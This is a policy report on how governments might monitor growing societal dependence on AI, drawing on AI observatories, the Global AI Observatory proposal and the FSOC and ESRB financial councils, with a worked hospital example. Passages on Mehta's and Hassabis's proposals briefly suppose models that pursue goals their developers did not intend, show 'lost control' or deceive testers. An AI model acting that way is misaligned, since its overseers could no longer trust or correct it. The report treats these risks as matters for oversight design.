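The best-known observatory is the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI. Its incidents monitor searches news reports for events in which AI caused or could have caused harm. The observatory also publishes an index of how far countries have implemented the OECD's recommendation on AI, and it invites developers of advanced AI to report how they reduce risks.

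HIIG's *Algorithms under scrunity*, an overview by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, describes several others:

| Observatory | Where | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI | OECD | AI policies and strategies in 69 countries |
| AI Watch | European Commission | The EU's AI market, capabilities and policies |
| IRCAI | Slovenia, under UNESCO | AI for sustainable development |
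| OBVIA | Canadian universities | Social effects of AI and digital technology |
| OBIA | Brazil, under the national AI plan for 2024–2028 | AI's effects, with input from many social groups |

The overview also lists the Global Partnership on AI, which has since merged its work with the OECD's.

HIIG wants observatories to ask who benefits from an AI system and whom it harms. One of its examples is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that disproportionately targeted poor neighbourhoods and migrants until a court ruled that it violated human rights. HIIG thinks an observatory could have found the pattern earlier, which is plausible, but unfairness and dependence are separate problems. A fraud-detection system could treat every neighbourhood alike and still leave the agency with no investigators who can work without it.

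### Why incident counts miss dependence

An incidents monitor records failures, but dependence can grow fastest when AI works well, because managers then feel safe letting experienced staff go.

AI incidents can fall while reliance on AI grows. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a post on the observatory's blog. In a country with 100,000 firms and average adoption, that is an increase from 8,700 firms to 20,200. If 1% of these firms had an AI incident serious enough to reach the news in 2023, and better models had cut this to 0.4% by 2025, the number of firms with such an incident would have fallen from 87 to about 81, even though more than twice as many firms were using AI.

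| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 8,700 | 20,200 |
| Share of them with a reported incident | 1% | 0.4% |
| Reported incidents | 87 | 81 |

Each firm's AI would have become safer, but more than twice as many firms as before would have a problem if AI stopped working. A minister who saw only the last row would think that little had changed.

Policy counts have an even weaker link to dependence, because a government can publish an AI strategy that few organisations follow, and organisations can come to rely on AI without a national strategy.

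Registers of AI use come closer to monitoring dependence. The EU's Public Sector Tech Watch had recorded over 1,200 uses of AI in public administrations by 2024, according to the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. A tool that sorts planning applications, for example, would be one entry when a town tried it on 20 applications, and still one entry five years later, when it handled all 6,000 and the planning clerks had retired. The register would become a rough record of dependence if it also listed how many staff could do the work without the tool and when they last did so.

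Incident reports can occasionally reveal dependence too. If a hospital cancels operations because its AI scheduling system is down and nobody can draw up the schedule by hand, an investigator can record the lack of a fallback along with the fault. But this evidence comes only from organisations whose AI has already failed.

### What became of AI Watch

HIIG describes AI Watch as if it were still running, but according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, it operated from 2018 to 2022, ending in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. It monitored the EU's AI capacity and policies, and the uptake and impact of AI. Its dashboards are still online, but their data was last updated in 2020, so they don't cover the spread of generative AI.

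The mistake is easy to make because the Commission kept using the name AI Watch. In February 2026 the website still carried research news under that name, including the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), about how to test AI models for risks without overburdening developers.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre now publishes its AI work through a Scientific AI Hub. The hub's tasks include tracking how science, healthcare and public administration use AI, according to the European Commission's *About AI Watch*. The hub also builds on AI Watch's methods to follow investment, research networks and AI adoption.

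A new European AI Observatory is meant to go further. The Commission planned to set it up in the second quarter of 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption*. On 19 May, the European Commission (2026) still called it "upcoming". Its planned work includes developing indicators of AI's impact and analysing how AI changes industries and labour markets (Western Balkans Info Hub, *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance*). The observatory will start by tracking public and private investment in AI, using a method the Commission developed with the OECD.

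Investment is a poor measure of dependence. A city that pays €40,000 a year for an AI translation service and closes its translation department has become more dependent than one that puts €4 million into a research laboratory. Impact indicators could be more useful, depending on what the Commission includes. But the observatory is part of a strategy that aims to increase the use of AI and promotes an "AI first policy" in public administration. Its staff would need enough independence to report that some offices were relying on AI too much.

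### The proposal for a Global AI Observatory

In July 2023, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a worldwide body in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that companies often keep the most important work on AI secret. Their model was the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, because it leaves policy decisions to governments.

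The observatory, GAIO for short, would have had six tasks:

1. Keep a global database of AI incidents in a standard format, with details of each system's purpose, training and testing.
2. Keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, ideally with rules giving outsiders access to the models.
3. Bring together basic facts about AI, such as spending, locations and uses.
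4. Run working groups on AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education, media and healthcare, and forecast changes in jobs and skills.
5. Offer governments options for regulation, including model laws.
6. Publish an annual report, with predictions and scenarios focused on technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

The register would have been the most useful part for studying dependence. Mulgan and colleagues wanted to choose systems for it by the number of people they affect, the total hours people spend interacting with them, and what is at stake. A cheap, weak model that thousands of town halls use could therefore have qualified, even though the EU's AI Act would not presume that it poses a systemic risk.

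However, person-hours can fall as dependence rises. Suppose 100 clerks each spend two hours a day working with an AI assistant, for a total of 200 person-hours. Their office then gives the whole task to an AI agent and keeps five clerks, who each spend an hour a day checking its work. Interaction falls to five person-hours a day, so the system looks one-fortieth as important by this measure, although the office would now find it much harder to do without. The number of people affected and the stakes would stay the same, which would help keep the system on the register. But none of the three measures would show whether the office could still do the work itself.

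Unlike the IPCC, GAIO would have published quick assessments of new developments and gathered evidence from thousands of scientists and members of the public. It might also have encouraged whistleblowers, using methods similar to the US government's rewards for people who report illegal conduct. Its members, including governments, scientific bodies and universities, would have nominated the experts.

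Mulgan and colleagues did not say who would pay for this work. A global register needs constant updating, so its costs would continue between annual reports. They expected that GAIO would have to persuade companies to share information, but did not explain how it would get information from those that refused.

Carnegie Council, an ethics institute working with the engineering association IEEE, had published a companion plan a day earlier. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) proposed four registers, with reports as close to real time as possible so that governments could respond before serious harm occurred. One register would have covered the history of AI systems, including the experience of countries that had used them. That register could have recorded what happened when a country tried to stop using an AI system.

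The Carnegie Council considered existing observatories, such as the OECD's, inadequate because they did not represent all countries, provide oversight or allow deep enough analysis. It expected a new global body to take time to set up, so it suggested running the observatory from an existing neutral organisation. Enforcement would have been a separate function, with limited powers.

### What happened to GAIO's six tasks

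GAIO never came into being as a single institution. Adam Day of the United Nations University referred to it in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*, and a year later the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI. The panel resembles GAIO in its annual report and its debt to the IPCC, but it has no incident database or register of systems. Other bodies do some of the remaining work:

| GAIO's task | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
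|---|---|
| Incident database | The OECD's incidents monitor |
| Register of important systems | No global register; the EU plans a database of high-risk systems |
| Basic facts about AI | OECD.AI and the Commission's planned observatory |
| Working groups on AI's effects | The UN panel, which can set up such groups |
| Options for regulation | The OECD's policy toolkit, with examples from different countries |
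| Annual report | The UN panel |

Mulgan and colleagues feared "multiple unconnected efforts, none of which achieve sufficient traction". The efforts are scattered, though it is too early to say that none will succeed. For monitoring dependence, the most important gap is the lack of a global register. Without one, an expert writing about AI in hospitals for the UN panel cannot look up how many hospitals rely on the same model.

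### The European advisers' statement

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and ethics advisory group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It opens by observing that "individuals, organisations and societies are becoming increasingly dependent" on AI, and that new forms of "societal and strategic dependency" arise as AI becomes embedded in public services, infrastructure and everyday life. This is one of the plainest descriptions of cumulative AI dependence by official advisers.

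DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, lists the statement's four recommendations: the EU should not weaken its rules, should move more slowly where AI is more dangerous, should learn to test models without relying on their developers, and should set up a safety system that keeps learning. That system would include continuous monitoring, incident reporting and lessons from near misses.

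The statement's abstract does not say which body should do the monitoring. It says "Europe" must become able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it, which could mean a larger AI Office, more work for the Joint Research Centre or a new agency. Because the abstract asks for monitoring as part of AI safety and security, officials could meet the request by checking AI systems for faults, without examining whether people were losing their skills.

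The Commission does not appear to have published a response by early December. Less than three weeks had passed, and the advice does not bind it.

One of the advisers' recommendations is stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are difficult to reverse. This would help with dependence if regulators applied it repeatedly, because a single check before deployment would miss later changes. For example, an office that adopts an AI system while it still has all its staff can go back to working without it within a week, but it might not be able to after five years without hiring or training anyone.

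The statement also calls for protecting human agency, and DG Humana asks whose. It imagines a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She may move any name, but she cannot see what the system left out. The applicants have no say in the ranking. Someone measuring dependence in that office would have to choose between testing whether the clerk could rank the applicants without the system and testing whether an applicant could get a person to reconsider the case. The results could differ, since an office might keep one skilled clerk and give applicants no way to reach her.

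A proposal from October is narrower but more specific about who should do the work. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, want a unit in the Commission's employment department, modelled on the UK's AI Economics Institute, that would publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. Participants in a Brussels workshop chose four priorities for it:

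- vacancies for junior staff
- exposure to AI and its adoption, by occupation
- changes that AI causes in how firms are organised
- the share of GDP that goes to labour

Junior vacancies could warn of a future shortage of people able to take work back from AI. But the unit would still be studying jobs, and a firm's employees can all keep their jobs while forgetting how to work without AI. Goodger and Wierzbicka also point out that AI companies hold the reliable usage figures, so the two want a law requiring the companies to give researchers access.

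### Would watching be enough?

A body that only monitors is inexpensive if it starts with existing surveys, and companies have less reason to oppose it than a regulator that could fine them. It can also begin before anyone agrees on a remedy.

Monitoring dependence on AI would suit the approach to uncertainty that Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe. When governments cannot estimate how likely a disaster is, they can still reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and preserve the ability to adapt. For example, nobody knows how likely a major AI model is to become unavailable for a month, but an official could count the hospitals that have no other way to schedule operations.

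Publication alone can change behaviour if people lacked the information. Suppose a hospital thinks that losing its AI system would cost it only €10 million, because it could borrow staff from neighbouring hospitals. With a 1% chance of this each year, the expected annual loss is €100,000, so the hospital decides against a fallback that costs €200,000 a year. An observatory then reports that all the neighbouring hospitals use the same model and would have no staff to spare if it failed. The hospital raises its estimate to €30 million, which brings the expected annual loss to €300,000 and makes the fallback worth buying.

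But if patients and their families would bear €25 million of that €30 million, the hospital's own expected loss is only €50,000 a year. The hospital could believe the whole report and still save money by doing nothing. Someone would then have to pay for the fallback or require the hospital to have one.

Environmental policy offers some evidence that publicity works. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, although the inventory set no limits on them. Other environmental rules and changes in reporting explain part of the fall. The law also required factories to report, and local people could see which factory to blame. An AI observatory might lack both advantages. Blame for cumulative dependence would be harder to assign if a thousand organisations had each made a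 small, defensible cut.

Even supporters of observatories do not rely on publicity alone. HIIG acknowledges that institutions can ignore an observatory's findings, that funders can press it to soften criticism, and that many observatories have precarious budgets. It calls for a legal right to data and formal channels to lawmakers, such as mandatory consultations. Its SyRI example also supports the objection, because a court had to rule against the system.

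An observatory may stay inexpensive and unopposed only while it avoids the most important questions. If it uses only published data, it will mostly repeat figures on adoption, investment and incidents. Finding out who could still work without AI would probably require a compulsory survey, which business groups could oppose.

Governments do accept compulsion for some AI risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Compulsion to address dependence has no comparable political support, partly because few figures show how serious dependence is. An observatory without powers to compel could help supply those figures, starting with public bodies, which governments can order to take part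 without a new law for private companies. The Commission could add the two questions about staff to the Public Sector Tech Watch, and national governments could tell their own agencies to answer them.

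## Should there be a dedicated council on societal AI dependence?

A council on AI dependence would be worth having if it could obtain data, publish its findings and require a public answer. The case for one that could impose duties on AI companies is much weaker, because there is no agreed way to measure dependence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US and the EU each created a similar council to look for dangers that build up across a whole financial system, and the records of those councils are a good guide to what an AI council could achieve.

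### Two councils created after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American financial regulator watched its own part of the system, and none had to look for risks that spanned several parts. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 to close this gap. The U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* gives it ten voting members: the Treasury secretary as chair, the heads of eight federal regulators, and an independent insurance expert. It must meet at least every three months. Its purposes include identifying risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace", so it can discuss AI.

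FSOC's main power is to designate a financial company as systemically important, which places the company under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Designation requires a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto. Under FSOC's original guidance, staff first screened companies on six simple measures, such as debt and total assets. They then studied those that stood out and asked for more information only from the few that remained.

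FSOC could not designate a typical AI developer, no matter how many banks relied on it. A company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets is financial, as Judge Collyer (2016) explained in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has nearly 40 voting members, most of them central bankers. It considers risks to financial stability "regardless of their origin", according to EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board*. The European Union's *Warnings and recommendations*, Article 16 of the ESRB's founding regulation, requires the board to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk. The board can also recommend a remedy, including new legislation. It cannot give orders, but recipients must act on its recommendations or explain why they haven't.

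| | FSOC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | US Treasury secretary | President of the European Central Bank |
| What starts an inquiry | A screening of companies, or the chair's agenda | Signs of a significant risk to the financial system |
| Strongest power | Designating a company for stricter supervision | Recommendations on an "act or explain" basis |
| Can it regulate companies itself? | No | No |

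### What the two councils have achieved

FSOC has designated only four companies (three insurers and the lender GE Capital), and none was still designated by the end of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). FSOC released GE Capital because the company had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%, which suggests that designation can change a company's behaviour. But the insurer Prudential was larger when FSOC released it than when FSOC designated it.

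MetLife, another insurer, challenged its designation in court. It had learned in July 2013 that FSOC was considering designating it, and over the following year it met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC designated it in December 2014 by nine votes to one. Judge Collyer cancelled the designation in March 2016. She found that FSOC had departed from its published guidance on how it would judge a company's vulnerability and what counted as a threat to financial stability, while insisting that nothing had changed. She also found that it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The first Trump administration dropped the government's appeal.

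FSOC's approach also changes with the party in power. It made designation harder in 2019 and easier in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed largely restoring the 2019 approach, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in February that would make designation a last resort. *Establishing Certainty in Financial Regulations*, from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's lobby, welcomes this as a guardrail. *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations*, from the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, warns that FSOC's March proposal would erode the council's authority.

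In its first 15 years, FSOC used its formal power to recommend new rules to a regulator only once, in 2012, and the regulator acted. Its annual reports run to hundreds of pages, but most of their advice is to keep monitoring a problem or continue with current policy.

FSOC has had more success with the eight payment and clearing systems it designated in 2012, all of which are still designated. The Congressional Research Service thinks these designations caused little controversy because the extra duties concerned risk management and resembled rules the systems already followed. The insurers, by contrast, faced supervision by a banking regulator that never finished writing the rules for them.

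The ESRB's results are mixed too. In 2011 it recommended that every EU country give a named authority the legal task of protecting the financial system as a whole, and most soon did. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In 2019 it judged that six of the eight had not done enough, and sent them recommendations.

### Proposals for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the closest adaptation of this financial model to AI. A government coordinator would collect reports from AI developers and outside testers about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control. It would pass the reports to working groups of officials, independent experts and rotating staff from AI companies. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and could become law later. The most important developers would count as "Systemically Important AI Institutions"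 and face stricter safeguards.

One of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training. A and R run from 0 to 1 and compare the model's autonomy and reach with those of the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. For example, an experimental model with C = 10²⁶, A = 0.8 and R = 0.05 would score 4 × 10²⁴. A weaker model that most hospitals use, with C = 3 × 10²⁴, A = 0.2 and R = 0.9, would score 5.4 × 10²³, about a seventh as much. That order may be right for the danger Mehta has in mind, but the hospital model's score would stay the same if every hospital dismissed the last employee who could work without it. Mehta's system also applies only to AI that developers use internally, so it would not cover the hospital model.

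Mehta proposes that AI developers write plans for switching off a model, similar to the "living wills" that large banks must write for closing down in an orderly way. This would be useful for monitoring dependence, because writing the plans could reveal who relies on a model before anyone has to switch it off.

Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, written soon after Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, proposes a federal AI Control Council with a broader remit. The council would fund research on controlling AI. It could order companies to assess their systems' effects on society, and could itself audit them and impose remedies. It would only advise where a regulator already exists, but could intervene when effects cut across several regulators' areas, as might happen with a model that hospitals, courts and power companies all relied on. However,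 the council would examine advanced AI systems and their harmful effects, and the proposal does not address whether people could still work without those systems.

Several plans from 2026 focus on dangerous capabilities. In July, Google DeepMind head Hassabis called for a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency oversees. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, for tests of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Passing the tests could later become a condition for selling a model in the US, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers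 if necessary.

Hassabis's plan would exempt models below the frontier, so it would miss a cheap model that most hospitals could not do without. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. That agency would target the same small class of models. In July, the White House was reviewing its own FINRA-like plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

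| Proposal | What it would watch | Who would run it | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta's early-warning system | Risks building up across AI developers | A government coordinator with expert working groups | Stricter safeguards for riskier models, once it becomes law |
| AI Control Council (Brookings) | Advanced AI systems' effects on society | A new federal agency | Audits and binding remedies |
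| Standards body (Hassabis) | Dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Technical experts, with federal oversight | Keeping a model off the US market, after a voluntary phase |

None of these would focus on dependence, and there appears to be no published proposal for a council that would. A council in North Carolina comes close in one respect. Its roadmap for AI in state government, described in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), recommends that the state's technology and public safety departments and the National Guard prepare a statewide AI contingency plan by September 2027. The plan could cover how agencies would work during an AI outage, but the roadmap is only advisory.

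### How a council might handle a hospital model

Suppose a country has 200 hospitals and a council on AI dependence. Its members are the heads of the main regulators, the chief statistician and four independent experts, one of whom chairs it. The council can collect data through the statistical office and issue recommendations that recipients must either act on or explain why they haven't, but it cannot regulate anyone.

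The law requires the council to examine any AI model that more than half the organisations in an essential service use. The statistical office finds that 140 hospitals, or 70%, use products built on the same model. The model writes discharge letters, schedules operations and flags urgent scans. It has worked well for three years, and no hospital has broken a rule. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two possible long-term effects of such use: doctors losing diagnostic skills, and departments reorganising their work around AI with less human oversight.

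The council first requires the 140 hospitals to report how many patients they discharge each day, how many free beds they have and how much of the model's work their staff could do. Together they discharge 5,000 patients a day and have 6,000 free beds. They estimate that their staff could write 4,500 discharge letters a day by hand. If the model failed, another 500 patients each day would have to stay in bed waiting for their letters, and the free beds would last 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 days.

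These estimates could be too optimistic, so 14 of the hospitals switch the model off for two days as a test. Their results suggest that all 140 hospitals could write only 3,800 letters a day. The backlog would grow by 1,200 patients a day and fill the free beds in five days. Hospitals would then have to turn people away. The test also shows that the scans are less of a problem, because radiologists still read every one.

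The council wants hospitals to last 14 days. The backlog could then grow by at most 6,000 ÷ 14, or about 430 patients a day, so the hospitals would need to write roughly 770 more letters a day. At 15 letters per person, that takes 52 people. The council publishes a draft for comment.

Hospitals object that hiring 52 people at €60,000 each would cost €3.1 million a year. They suggest training 52 existing office staff for ten days a year instead, which at €300 a day would cost €156,000. Without the extra letter-writers, a 14-day outage would mean turning away 1,200 patients on each of the last nine days, or 10,800 in total. If such an outage has a 1% chance each year, hospitals would turn away an average of 108 patients a year. Training would therefore cost about €1,400 for each patient a hospital would otherwise turn away, compared with €29,000 for hiring.

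Nine months after the data request, the council publishes its recommendation to the health ministry that hospitals train the staff, repeat the test every year and seek contracts that guarantee six months' notice before a provider retires a model. The report gives national totals but does not name the weakest hospitals, because an attacker could use that information. The ministry has six months to act or publish its reasons for not acting. It might reply that a two-week outage is much less likely than 1% a year.

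The published threshold and the cost calculation draw on lessons from the MetLife case. The council also avoids FSOC's most contested step, because it doesn't designate or try to supervise the model's developer.

### Objections that shape the design

AI has so many uses that a council on dependence could claim an interest in almost anything, from power grids to homework. FSOC and the ESRB avoid this problem by looking at any risk, but only for its effect on the financial system. An AI council could similarly study any model, but only for its effect on essential services such as healthcare, energy, payments and courts.

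This limit would exclude much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, including AI's influence on culture and politics. They also expect measures to limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. A council for essential services would therefore be a poor defence against gradual disempowerment as a whole, although its records would help settle whether critics such as Jedlička are right to doubt it.

A council might also delay useful AI. If a new system would prevent 200 deaths a year, making hospitals wait six months for permission to use it would result in about 100 preventable deaths. This is a strong argument against giving the council power to approve systems in advance. It is a much weaker argument against the council in the hospital case, which let hospitals use the model throughout and only asked them to prepare for its failure.

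Some hospitals might still delay adopting AI to avoid questionnaires and tests, and the council should also consider that drawback. FSOC's 2026 proposal goes further by having FSOC consider, for the first time, "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when identifying risks to financial stability (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). A council on AI could reasonably weigh lost growth against the benefits of a fallback, but counting slower adoption as a form of dependence would be odd.

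The worry about capture is that the council would come to serve the companies it watches, or would lack the knowledge to question them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that most of the people who can test frontier models work for private companies. They compare industry-funded testing with credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. But a council on dependence could avoid industry money, and it would mainly need skills other than testing frontier models. For example, a statistician and an experienced hospital manager could run the discharge-letter test without knowing how to train a model.

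The council's members may be a bigger problem. A health minister who had just spent €200 million on AI for hospitals would have little interest in a report about its weaknesses. FSOC's priorities follow those of its chair, the Treasury secretary, and its attention to climate change has come and gone under three successive secretaries. A January 2026 letter to the current secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), accuses FSOC of having "failed to execute its critical mission" in 2025 by serving a deregulation agenda. In its current discussions of AI, FSOC is looking for the "highest-value" uses as well as risks, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*.

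An independent chair would help, but a fixed term may not be enough to protect that independence. Congress gave the director of the research office at the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) a six-year term, and no director has completed one. FSOC's law may offer a better safeguard by requiring each voting member to state every year either that all reasonable steps are being taken to protect financial stability or what more should be done. Under a similar rule, a statistician on an AI council who disagreed with the health minister would have to say so publicly.

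Mehta raises the opposite danger, that a government could use such a body to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. Remedies include collecting as little data as possible, penalising its use for anything outside the body's mandate, and making lawmakers renew that mandate periodically. A council on dependence should adopt all three, since a list of hospitals that cannot work without AI would also be useful to a hostile state.

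### Objections that could defeat the idea

Some people would say that dependence on AI is harmless. Everyone depends on electricity, and nobody wants a council to track who could still work without it. Hassabis compares artificial general intelligence to the discovery of electricity or fire. If AI becomes as reliable as the power supply, it may be sensible to give up some old skills, as most accountants did when they stopped adding long columns of figures by hand.

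This objection defeats only a council that treats all dependence as bad. Societies closely monitor their dependence on electricity, for example. EU law requires member countries to prepare plans for electricity crises, and hospitals keep and test backup generators. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, hospitals kept running on their generators. An AI council would check whether hospitals had a similar backup in case their AI model failed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that what matters is whether people can reverse delegation in practice, and that tested fallbacks and retained expertise make this easier.

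An AI failure can also be harder to notice than a power cut, because an AI model can stay online while giving thousands of users the same wrong answer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that adding more AI agents does not reduce this risk if they all share a foundation model.

A more serious objection is that there is no agreed measure or threshold, so a council might publish an impressive index of national dependence that means very little. Mehta acknowledges that AI rules that borrow ratios and tiers from banking could look rigorous and so provide "false assurance". Banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between large banks.

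One way around this may be to use a measure that fits each service, as the council did in the hospital case with the number of days until the beds are full. A court might use the number of urgent hearings it could hold, and a power company the number of faults it could repair. The council would not have to add these measures together. It could also follow central banks, which compare the growth of credit with the growth of the economy. Officials are not bound by the result, but they have to explain their decision in light of it.

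Organisations could still manipulate the figures, for example by choosing their best staff for a test. Banks have similarly used favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and international rules now limit how much they can gain from this. If a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard method and €50 billion under its own model, it must use at least €72.5 billion. A council could similarly check each hospital's own estimate against a surprise test.

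None of this would provide a legal threshold strong enough to justify placing a company under special supervision. FSOC lost in court to MetLife even though it had published definitions and a formal process, and a council on AI dependence would start with less. The measurement objection is therefore decisive, at least for now, against a council that can designate companies, but not against one that publishes evidence and recommends remedies.

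Existing regulators could perhaps monitor AI dependence without a new council. Health regulators know far more about hospitals than a small central staff would, and many governments already assess national risks such as floods and pandemics. Governments could also treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure. CyberScoop reports that this status in the US gives operators access to federal help with security and keeping services running. But it would protect the model's provider without showing whether a hospital could cope if that protection failed.

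Regulators also tend to miss risks they share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even finance's tools for system-wide risk focus on human failure rather than interactions between AI agents. Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB, said that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Most regulators outside finance have no equivalent of the ESRB.

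Someone must also have a duty to coordinate. A country with a strong statistical office and a regular national risk assessment could give them this duty by law, leaving little reason to create a separate council. FSOC had the equivalent of only 36 full-time staff in 2024, although its research office had another 162. This objection to a new institution therefore holds only where a government gives an existing one the same subject, access to data and duty to report.

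Finally, governments may ignore the council, because AI saves money in this year's budget and the benefit of a fallback may never be seen. "Act or explain" makes a refusal public, but a minister can comply with a weak explanation that few voters will read.

The ESRB's experience suggests that whether governments comply depends heavily on what they are asked to do. Naming an authority for financial stability was easy, and most governments did it. Cooling a housing market can require making mortgages harder to get, and six of the eight countries had not done enough three years after the warning. Training 52 office workers would be an easy request. A council would probably have much more trouble persuading a ministry to rehire hundreds of caseworkers whose dismissal had just saved it money.
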